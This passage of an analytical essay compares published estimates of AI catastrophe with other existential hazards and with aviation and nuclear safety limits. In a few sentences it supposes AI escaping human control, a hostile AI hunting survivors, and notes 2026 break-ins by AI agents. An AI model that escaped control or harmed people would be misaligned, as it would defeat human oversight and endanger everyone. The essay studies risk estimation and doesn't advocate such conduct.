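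Faster progress also affects only part of the argument for catastrophe. The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's argument had given its first premise, that advanced AI would become possible by 2070, an 80% probability. Raising that to 100% and changing nothing else would increase the product of their six answers only from 0.21% to 0.26%. They disagreed with him mainly about the later premises, and a mathematics contest provides little evidence about those.

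### What a good record can prove

In the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had no clear relationship with people's estimates of existential risk. Some accurate forecasters were worried and others were not, so picking the best performers would not have settled the dispute. It is still reasonable to prefer an accurate forecaster's opinion to a stranger's, because predicting next year's events well shows useful skills, such as paying attention to evidence and not being overconfident.

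Small probabilities are also very hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 unrelated events a 0.1% chance. About one of them should happen if the forecaster is right, and about three if the true chance is 0.3%. Either count could easily occur under either probability, so even a thousand questions would hardly distinguish the two. Few forecasters have answered close to that many questions about events that rare.

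For extinction there is only one case. Imagine that the tournament's two figures, 3% and 0.38%, are the only candidates, and that an observer in 2022 considers them equally likely to be right. If the world reaches 2100 safely, the observer should become slightly more confident in the lower figure:

0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) = 50.7%

Seventy-eight years of waiting would have changed the observer's confidence by less than one percentage point. Human extinction would be stronger evidence for the higher figure, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

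### Checking an AI risk model

In 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to test models of AI risk, meaning the calculations that turn a scenario into an estimate. An insurer can check a flood risk model against past floods, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model.

Smaller incidents provide some evidence, but the records are poor. Jackson and colleagues point out that databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI was involved, and that different sources can give very different figures for the damage from an attack.

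The workshop's experts suggested several partial checks. The first is to vary each input and see how much the result changes. For example, better figures for the first two steps in Hellman's calculation for nuclear war would hardly narrow his range, because the range came from the last two. This test shows where better evidence would help most, but a model can pass it and still be wrong.

Researchers can also check one part of a risk model by experiment. For example, they can measure how much better novice hackers do with an AI system and compare the result with the number in the model. The laboratory trial described earlier could provide a similar check for biology. An assumed fivefold improvement for beginners using the AI of mid-2025 would have failed, because the top of the trial's range was 2.62. Assumptions of a 1.5-fold improvement and of no improvement at all would both have passed.

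Analysts can also build several models with different assumptions. If the results are similar, they deserve more confidence, unless the models all share the same mistake. Jackson and colleagues add that two models may give different estimates of a risk's size and still show the same safeguard reducing it most. That may be enough information to choose a safeguard.

Some workshop participants thought superforecasters could partly replace specialists in supplying the inputs. Others doubted this would work for technical questions, such as how much a language model helps with a particular step of a cyberattack. Murray and colleagues have also used language models to simulate experts, but this means an AI system is helping to assess the danger from similar systems. Jackson and colleagues call for much more testing of this method.

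They also warn that many current models may give only a *lower bound*, a figure the true risk probably exceeds, because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. This makes risks hard to rank, because if the risk from AI is at least 1% and the risk from another technology is at least 0.4%, either could be greater. Reactor studies that leave out sabotage have the same weakness.

### Why reactor studies are easier to check

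Engineers can test the individual estimates in a reactor study long before a reactor melts down. If the invented plant's generators fail to start 2% of the time, engineers should see about 20 failures in 1,000 attempts, and chance would rarely produce fewer than 11 or more than 29. Sixty failures would show that the 2% estimate was wrong, and the engineers could correct the study.

Good data on a reactor's parts don't validate the whole risk study, since a thousand separate tests of one generator would not show that a flood could disable both generators. The record of meltdowns provides a second, weaker check on the study's estimates.

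An AI risk model has much less of the first kind of evidence and none of the second. An AI test score is a poor substitute for a generator's failure rate, because the generator test measures the same failure that appears in the fault tree, while the AI test measures a skill that someone would still have to use to cause harm. The generator will also be much the same next year, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months, and researchers then have to repeat the experiment.

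Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend recording the assumption behind every number, with the evidence for it, and revising the estimate when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system. Aircraft engineers and reactor operators can update many of their figures on a regular schedule, but an estimate for AI could be out of date before the next scheduled review.

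## What have published comparisons of AI with other risks done?

Despite these weaknesses, several authors have ranked AI with other hazards in a single table. Others have compared experts' estimates of AI risk with the safety limits that regulators set for aircraft and reactors. The best-known public comparison has no numbers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) recounts that in May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

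### Toby Ord's table

Toby Ord published an influential ranking in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Aird (2020) lists the results in a public database of such estimates:

- "unaligned" AI, whose goals conflict with human ones: 10%
- engineered pandemics: about 3%
- nuclear war and climate change: 0.1% each
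- natural pandemics and supervolcanoes: 0.01% each
- asteroids and comets: 0.0001%

With a few other hazards, the total comes to about one in six.

Ord's risk estimates are comparable in most respects. He made them all himself, and they cover the same outcome, period and people at risk. They are also all unconditional, so his 10% for AI already allows for the chance that nobody builds a dangerous AI by 2120.

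The evidence behind the rows is much less equal. Astronomers can count asteroids, but the AI figure is Ord's judgement. He warned that the numbers were meant to show "the right order of magnitude". If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the risk would be 3% to 30% for AI and 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics, so either could be greater. The risk from nuclear war, at 0.03% to 0.3%, would still be far lower than either.

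The table also includes only the harm a hazard does directly. In an interview, Ord guessed that if climate change were not an issue for the next century, total existential risk would fall by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, which is up to ten times the 0.1% in his table. He was thinking of international tension and the effort that climate change diverts from other problems. The estimate for nuclear war would presumably also be higher if it included the effects of nuclear war on other dangers.

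### The 2022 tournament

For each hazard, the tournament described in the last section asked about "catastrophe", in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction", in which fewer than 5,000 people are left. The superforecasters' medians appear here beside Ord's estimates.

| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
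|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| All causes | 17% | 1% | 9.05% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Dividing their median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe implies that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 2% of nuclear ones.

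Ord and the superforecasters disagree about how some risks compare with each other. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is five times theirs. They also rank nuclear war and engineered pandemics in the opposite order from Ord. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out both differences. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, concluded that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between hazards and disagree only about the size of the risks, which is roughly true of nuclear war and natural hazards but not of AI.

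The specialists gave much higher figures, but a similar ratio. According to another comment on the same page, the median nuclear specialist put extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, and the AI specialists' 3% is about five and a half times that. When the same person judges both hazards, the ratio may be more reliable than either number, since the institute found that people who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others. If someone's numbers are all three times too high, their ratio is still right. The specialists' ratio doesn't have this advantage, because its two figures come from different people.

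The pandemic rows also come from a separate survey. The tournament's funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens in detail could spread dangerous ideas, so the institute asked about pathogens only once, after the tournament, and the forecasters never debated their answers. The superforecasters gave natural pandemics a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe but gave natural causes in general only 0.05%, so either the general question left out pandemics or the two answers contradict each other.

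The follow-up survey also included a conditional question about AI. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The same people had put extinction from AI at 0.225% without that assumption. Comparing the 1% with the 0.074% for nuclear war makes AI look about 14 times as dangerous, whereas the matching unconditional figure makes it three times as dangerous.

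Even the two AI figures aren't quite comparable, because the follow-up question asked about human extinction without naming a cause. If the superforecasters took the question literally, their 1% would mean that AGI adds nothing to the risk, since they also gave 1% for extinction from all causes in the main tournament. They probably answered as if the question were about AI, but the wording doesn't confirm this.

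Hadshar's table also includes other people's estimates, some of which measure very different things. It lists Carlsmith's 14% among the figures for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. That figure is his probability that power-seeking AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage, which could happen without killing anywhere near 800 million people. Hadshar explains this in a footnote, but a reader who looks only at the table could conclude that Carlsmith thought the same event was six or seven times as likely as the superforecasters did.

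The participants considered more than probability when they divided resources among the hazards. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. But when the superforecasters imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these hazards, they gave the most to nuclear war. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as the hazard with the least funding relative to its size.

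All these forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT. The participants made their last changes a month earlier, on 31 October 2022, and Ord's book is older.

### Shares of the total risk

Metaculus users' forecasts, which were used in a calculation from about 2023, give a third ranking. The users gave AI and nuclear war the same chance, 9.6%, of killing more than a tenth of humanity this century. But they gave AI a 7.2% chance of killing more than 95%, and nuclear war only 0.38%.

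The calculation then multiplies these figures by guesses of how likely the survivors would be to die out, which gives a 2.8% chance of extinction from AI, 0.3% from nuclear war and 0.2% from synthetic biology. Each result is converted into a share of the total risk so that it can be compared with Ord's table.

| Hazard | Share of total risk: Ord | Share of total risk: Metaculus calculation |
|---|---|---|
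| AI | 60% | 67% |
| Engineered pandemics or synthetic biology | 20% | 5% |
| Nuclear war | 0.6% | 7% |
| Climate change | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Shares are a reasonable way to compare people who disagree about how dangerous the world is, but they can make two estimates look closer than they are. AI has a similar share in both columns, even though Ord's probability is more than three times the other. The estimates also cover different outcomes, since Ord included catastrophes that leave survivors.

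The guesses about survivors are also questionable. They depend mainly on damage to infrastructure and the climate. They imply that humanity would die out after 39% of AI disasters that killed more than 95% of people, compared with 43% of such nuclear disasters. But unlike a nuclear war, which ends when the missiles run out, a hostile AI might keep hunting the survivors. If so, the calculation understates the gap between AI and nuclear war.

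Metaculus forecasts can also change a great deal. Hadshar lists 4% for an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, less than half of the 9.6% in this calculation. In the March 2026 forecast mentioned earlier, AI accounts for about 3 of the 5 percentage points for extinction or near-extinction by 2100. This 60% share is the same as in Ord's table six years before.

### A database with separate sheets

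Aird designed his database to keep conditional and unconditional estimates apart. The unconditional sheet includes estimates of the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe, but not separate estimates of the chance that a war happens and the chance that it would be existential if it did. Another sheet holds estimates of less extreme disasters. Aird also converts some estimates to a common period, so John Leslie's 30% chance of extinction over five centuries becomes about 7% over one century.

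Conditional and unconditional estimates are difficult to keep on separate sheets. The unconditional sheet in the May 2020 version includes a 5% estimate from an AI Impacts survey for "extremely bad" effects of high-level machine intelligence, but the survey question, described earlier, tells people to assume such machines will exist. Another entry comes from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who gave humanity a 50% chance of not surviving AI, on the condition that the AI was truly superintelligent. Aird acknowledges that it is often hard to be sure what an estimate assumes, and he asked readers to report mistakes.

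Even when all the estimates are converted to a century, they still describe different outcomes. The database's century-long estimates of total risk average 18.2%, but that average combines several estimates of human extinction with the astronomer Martin Rees's even odds that present civilisation will survive the century. Without Rees's estimate, the average is 13.5%.

The older entries are a reason for caution about rankings. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, the median participant gave weapons made with molecular nanotechnology a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, the same as for superintelligent AI and five times the figure for nuclear war. In 2020, Ord put a group of other man-made risks, including nanotechnology, at 2% combined.

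Aird gives James Fodor's estimate of existential risk from unaligned AI as 0.05%, while Hadshar gives it as 0.0005%, a hundredfold difference. Since 0.05% is 0.0005 as a fraction, whoever made the copying error may have added a percent sign without converting the number. Aird also notes that the estimators had often seen one another's figures, so the database's entries may not be independent evidence.

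### RAND's table of six hazards

The summary table in the assessment by Willis and colleagues at RAND resembles the others, but its likelihood column measures something else.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Event it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | 6.7 in 100,000 a year | A supereruption |
| Asteroids and comets | Once in about 10 million years | An impact by an object about 3 km wide |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to more than 80% this century | A nuclear war of any outcome |
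| Climate change | Less than 1% | Warming of more than 4°C |
| Pandemics | No number | |
| AI | No number; "deeply uncertain" | |

Each number in the table is for an event near the start of a chain that could end in catastrophe. A supereruption becomes a global catastrophe only if its ash and gases cool the climate enough to ruin harvests and people then fail to find other food. A nuclear war could stop after one bomb or kill billions. Estimating the risk of catastrophe also requires the conditional probability that catastrophe follows the first event, which the table doesn't give.

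Ord's figures show how large that step can be. RAND's eruption rate works out at about 0.67% over a century, and Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano at 0.01%. Together they imply that about one supereruption in 67 would destroy humanity's potential. For the largest asteroids, the same calculation gives one impact in ten. These figures are rough because they combine two sources, but they show that ranking hazards by how often they occur could give a different order from ranking them by how often they cause existential catastrophe.

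It would therefore be a mistake to use Ord's 10% for RAND's missing AI figure, because his number is the chance of the final outcome, existential catastrophe. The AI equivalent of an eruption rate would be something like the yearly chance that a powerful system escapes human control, regardless of what happens next.

The estimates also cover different periods. The supervolcano figure is for one year, the nuclear range is for a century, and the climate figure has no stated period, although Congress had asked about the next 30 years. Over 30 years, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.2%.

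AI would be hard to place in the table even with a good estimate, because RAND's main concern in that row is that AI makes nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse, and each of those already has its own row. A chart in the summary avoids this overlap by showing unaligned AGI separately from AI's effects on existing risks. The chart compares hazards by how widely they would be felt and how good the evidence is, so RAND could draw it without estimating probabilities. RAND found little evidence of any kind about the likelihood or consequences of AI risks.

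RAND did not rank AI against supervolcanoes, so its table does not support claims that AI is more or less dangerous than a supervolcano.

### Safety limits for aircraft and reactors

Other comparisons use a *safety limit*, the highest level of risk that a regulator or developer has declared acceptable. The most quoted limit comes from aviation. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

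The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where that number comes from. Faults in aircraft systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million flight-hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so they divided the target among them:

1/10,000,000 per hour ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour for each failure

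The limit therefore applies to one kind of failure. The limit for all system failures together is one in 10 million per hour, and it excludes other causes, such as pilot error. A limit is also not an estimate of the actual risk. When regulators chose the target, the actual rate was about four times as high.

The FAA also defines the strictest category in words. Under *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), an "extremely improbable" failure is one that nobody expects to happen during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a given type. This is consistent with the numerical definition. If 1,000 planes of one type each fly 60,000 hours, they fly 60 million hours in total, and a failure with a rate of one in a billion per flight hour would happen 0.06 times on average.

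Nuclear regulators often set limits on the danger to one person. Koessler and colleagues report that in Britain, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those levels, British safety regulation commonly requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for a plant to add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of early death from accidents. If that existing risk is 1 in 2,000 a year, the plant may add up to 1 in 2 million.

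Actual risks can be far below such a limit. The neighbour in the EPRI example had a calculated yearly risk of about 1 in 67 billion, more than 30,000 times lower than 1 in 2 million. Actual risks can also exceed the limit, as aviation's did, based on its accident record.

Limits on acceptable risk also vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. An author can therefore make AI look bad or tolerable by choosing between limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

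### Experts' AI estimates beside the limits

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of AI catastrophe from well-known figures. It lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10% to 25%, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Some people who want stricter rules for AI compare such estimates with the aviation limit of one in a billion, which is 100 million times smaller than 10%. They argue that society accepts far more risk to everyone from AI than it would accept to the passengers of one plane.

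Comparing an estimate with a limit is reasonable, but the factor of 100 million is meaningless because it comes from comparing the end of humanity at some unstated time with one kind of failure in one hour of one flight.

A fairer comparison uses expected deaths worldwide per year. Suppose airliners fly 50 million hours a year and an average fatal accident kills 150 people. The target of one accident per 10 million hours would then allow five accidents and 750 deaths a year. A 10% chance of human extinction from AI over a century, spread evenly, is about 0.105% a year, or 8.4 million expected deaths annually, which is about 11,000 times what the aviation target allows. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, expected deaths from AI would still be about 500 times the aviation target.

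So the argument is much weaker than it first looks, though it doesn't depend on accepting Hinton's or Amodei's estimate. It relies on measuring risk by expected deaths, which has all the problems described earlier, and on taking a small probability of extinction seriously.

In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compared AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products are safe enough. An aircraft maker who said that nobody could estimate the risk of a new plane would not get permission to fly it. AI developers are therefore helped less than it may seem by the objection that the AI figures are opinions, while aircraft engineers test their parts.

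A better objection is that regulators also consider benefits. Society might accept a higher risk from a technology that could cure many diseases than from a new model of airliner. Koessler and colleagues say that maritime regulators use company revenue to measure an industry's benefits. They doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect fundamental scientific advances. But while AI's benefits could justify a higher risk limit, they wouldn't show that any particular risk is below that limit.

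### Is AI too new for limits?

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post by staff and partners rather than an official position, reports on a meeting at the 2025 AI Action Summit. Experts from the nuclear and aviation industries met with AI companies and officials there to discuss safety limits. Participants said limits like aviation's would be hard to set for AI, mainly because the most advanced systems are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from, and because they have so many uses that it is hard to list what might go wrong.

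Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people started discussing limits for it. The history described earlier partly supports them, because the industry later developed useful limits even though its first official estimates were little more than guesses. But engineers could check a reactor against a limit only after they had failure rates for its parts, and AI developers have no equivalent yet. The nuclear example is therefore a good reason to start discussing limits for AI now, but it gives little reason to expect that anyone will be able to check AI systems against them soon.

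Participants also warned that a precise number can hide a value judgement. A government can't determine from data how many deaths are acceptable, even if a limit of 1 in a million looks scientific.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use risk limits before anyone can estimate AI risk reliably. They distinguish three kinds of threshold:

- A **compute threshold** is an amount of computing used to train a model. It is easy to measure but says little about danger, so it should only pick out models that need a closer look.
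- A **capability threshold** is something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards.
- A **risk threshold** is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

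In an invented example, a regulator decides that AI may add at most 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that 100 groups attempt such an attack each year and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so the baseline risk is 0.1% a year. An AI that raised each group's chance of success by half would add 0.05 points. The developer would therefore look for the test result at which experts expect that increase, and require stronger safeguards for models that reach or exceed it.

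A conditional estimate works well here because the developer needs to know the risk *given* a certain capability. In the biorisk survey described earlier, the assumed capabilities added 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, and strong safeguards cancelled most of the increase. A regulator who allowed an increase of 0.5 points could conclude that a model with those capabilities needs the safeguards.

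The method still depends on its underlying estimates. If 1,000 groups were attempting attacks instead of 100, the AI in the invented example would add 0.5 points, ten times the limit. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and say risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They also worry that a company could produce an artificially low estimate to stay under a limit. They suggest, among other things, asking different experts about different steps of an attack, so no one can easily aim for a particular total.

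Choosing the baseline is another problem. A company could measure the risk its model adds relative to a world without AI or to one that already has its competitors' models. If every company assumes that its rivals will soon release something just as dangerous, each can claim to add almost no risk, even if together they could add a great deal.

Koessler and colleagues still see advantages in stating a limit in advance. Doing so makes it harder for a company to decide a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. It can also show that a company's threshold for hacking allows much more risk than its threshold for biology, which is hard to notice when thresholds describe only what a model can do.

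### What laws and companies require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but sets no numerical limit. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations may pose a systemic risk, and requires its developer to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

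At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by a model's capabilities instead of by a probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the time all used capabilities. OpenAI called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

The frameworks have changed since then. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). OpenAI still uses capability levels. When GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, OpenAI restricted who could use the model's full hacking abilities. An aviation engineer would also want to know how likely those abilities are to cause a disaster with the restrictions in place,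 and what likelihood OpenAI would consider too high.

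## Should conditional AI scenarios and unconditional estimates be compared at all?

Some researchers think nobody should rank AI against asteroids or nuclear war by probability, because the AI figures are too weak and the dangers too different. Others reply that governments already rank these dangers whenever they set a budget, and that an open ranking is easier to criticise than a hidden one.

### Budgets already contain a ranking

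Suppose another $1 million would remove 0.1% of the risk from asteroids or 1% of the risk from AI, and that the two disasters would be equally bad. Spending the money on asteroids then makes sense only if the asteroid risk is at least ten times the AI risk. A budget official may never have considered that ratio, but a critic can calculate it and compare it with published estimates. In Ord's table, for example, the AI risk is 100,000 times the asteroid risk.

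*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that societies spend little on preventing catastrophes partly because few people have expressed the benefits in money, the unit governments use for most other choices. It cites an estimate that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while billions went to making AI more capable.

But a budget reflects more than the size of each risk. Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent a supereruption, so a government that spends nothing on prevention may still take eruptions seriously. AI, unlike a supervolcano, also has benefits to weigh against its risks. Still, an official who wants to know what additional spending would achieve needs at least a rough idea of how much risk there is to remove.

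### Price's low bar

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) objected that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

A precaution that would prevent a disaster is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is greater than the cost divided by the loss. If the loss would be $100 trillion, a $100 million precaution is worth taking at any probability above one in a million, while a $1 trillion precaution is worth taking only above 1%.

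Price argues that if AI could kill everyone, people who dismiss the danger need much stronger evidence than people who want others to take it seriously. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas to show that the burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

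He answers the objection that AI probabilities don't rest on data by citing the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals for its booster rockets had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. They had no large statistical trials either, and their managers overruled them. NASA's management was aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' rough estimate.

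However, the engineers had much better evidence than AI forecasters do. They had designed the system, as Price acknowledges, and they had seen damaged seals on earlier flights. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 may be a similar warning. But the engineers understood how a leaking seal could destroy a rocket, whereas nobody knows how likely a break-in is to lead to human extinction.

The low bar is also open to abuse, because someone could demand almost any precaution by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. Price answers that decision-makers should rely on the experts who raise the concern, and that the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. But sceptics dispute those probabilities, so his answer will persuade only people who already give them some weight.

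It is also unclear how low the limit on risk should be. By Price's estimate, about one commercial flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and he suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk from AI that threatens the species. He doesn't say whether the limit applies to a year, a century or the release of one model. A risk of one in 10 million a year adds up to one in 100,000 over a century, so the choice of period alone could change the limit by a factor of 100.

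His principle is a good reason to study a danger before anyone can measure it, but it doesn't justify ranking AI above nuclear war, which would also be terrible enough to deserve attention even if it were unlikely.

### When a rough figure is enough

An uncertain estimate can be enough to settle a decision if it is far from the threshold for acting. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A government that would act on any risk above 0.1% would act on either estimate, but one that would act only above 1% needs to know which group is right.

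Medians can hide wider disagreement, though. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a quarter of the AI specialists gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. Some of those superforecasters may have given figures below even the 0.1% line. A rough figure settles the matter only if all reasonable estimates are on the same side of the line.

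### Why RAND did not rank by probability

Willis and colleagues did not centre RAND's 2024 assessment on probabilities, for two reasons. First, evidence was limited for many of the hazards: AI is new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and scientists poorly understand some of the processes behind extreme climate change. Second, although structured questioning of experts can sometimes fill gaps in the data, the team had little confidence that it would work for such new or poorly understood risks.

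They also thought the hazards were too different. Asteroids hit the Earth through a natural process, nuclear war depends on human decisions, and AI is a technology people develop for its benefits. The team wrote that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". For instance, two hazards might each have a 1% probability but require different responses, such as a telescope for one and a treaty for the other.

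Besides deaths, the assessment counted damage to ecosystems, failures of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. A disaster that killed relatively few people but brought civil society to a halt could still be a catastrophe.

A ranked list hides this information, but a report can print a probability next to it, as RAND's summary table does for four of its six hazards. Leaving the number out can also mislead people, because some will take the blank to mean the risk is small. Willis and colleagues warn in a footnote that low confidence is not the same as low probability. Without a number, an official dividing a budget still has to guess how large the risk is, and may guess worse than a specialist would. RAND's argument is therefore stronger against ranking hazards by probability alone than against estimating the probabilities.

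### Can anyone justify a number for extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. In their view, a forecaster can defend a probability with past cases, a theory or a good track record, and people forecasting extinction from AI have none of these.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a *reference class*. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

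Theory helps scientists estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and how governments will manage it.

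A forecaster's track record is little help because scoring rules barely penalise overestimates of tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing reliably that the other forecaster was better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

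Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government needs to justify the harm its restrictions cause. If it stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it would harm the companies and their users because of a danger that reasonable people doubt. They therefore put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, while Price puts it on people who dismiss the risk.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because precautions differ so much in cost. With the earlier figures, a 0.1% risk would justify a $100 million precaution but not a $1 trillion one. It is reasonable to fund research on little evidence but to require much more before banning a technology.

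Numbers can also confuse readers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic after millions of people discovered that AI researchers debate figures such as 10% and 20%. But words are no clearer, since "a serious risk" might mean 1% to one person and 50% to another.

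One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the essay's own policy claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they can know this if the risk is so uncertain. They favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also work well if the risk is high. The objection is fair, because the essay gives good reasons to distrust any particular number but doesn't show that restrictions would be a mistake, which Narayanan and Kapoor promised to argue later.

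Their standard would also rule out most other comparisons. They treat asteroids as an exception among existential risks, so by the same reasoning nobody could use a probability of extinction from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic to set policy either.

### The risk if nobody acts

Another reader raised a problem with unconditional estimates in particular. Suppose an asteroid will certainly destroy humanity unless a space mission deflects it, and the mission has a 99% chance of success. The unconditional risk is 1%, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission because the risk is so low.

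An unconditional estimate of AI risk can mislead a government because it already accounts for the precautions that forecasters expect people to take. To decide whether to take a precaution, the government needs to compare estimates of the risk with and without it, and both of those estimates are conditional.

The reader doubted that anyone could define what the risk from AI would be without precautions, since companies make their systems more reliable and controllable as a normal part of developing a product. That is a good objection to estimating the risk in a world with no safety work at all. But a government considering a particular rule only needs to compare the world with that rule to the world without it.

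### Safeguards nobody has listed

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises the calculation based on four survival stories. In that calculation, humanity faces a 6.25% risk if each safeguard has a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones have failed. Grossi argues that the number depends too heavily on how the analyst divides up the possibilities.

For example, people would probably use AI to oversee other AI, and this works only if the AI doing the overseeing is aligned. If half of the 50% chance for oversight comes from such methods, oversight has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed. The risk becomes

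0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%.

This is an increase of half, though Grossi calls it roughly a third. If some oversight methods also depend on a successful ban on AI research, a similar adjustment raises the risk to 10.4%.

Safeguards missing from the list would have the opposite effect. Four more safeguards with the same 50% chance would cut the risk from 6.25% to 0.39%. Grossi sees no sensible way to choose the number of unknown safeguards. He calls this problem *state-space uncertainty*, meaning that the analyst may not know all the relevant possibilities. Someone who starts with even odds for every safeguard could therefore defend answers that differ by a factor of 27.

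He also describes *option uncertainty*, uncertainty about what an action will lead to. Suppose governments try to ban powerful AI after an accident and research loses its funding, but a powerful system eventually appears anyway, mostly because AI has improved itself. People would understand the system less than if research had continued, so the failed ban would have made oversight harder. An analyst could account for this by lowering the estimated chance that oversight works after a failed ban, but would have to think of the problem first.

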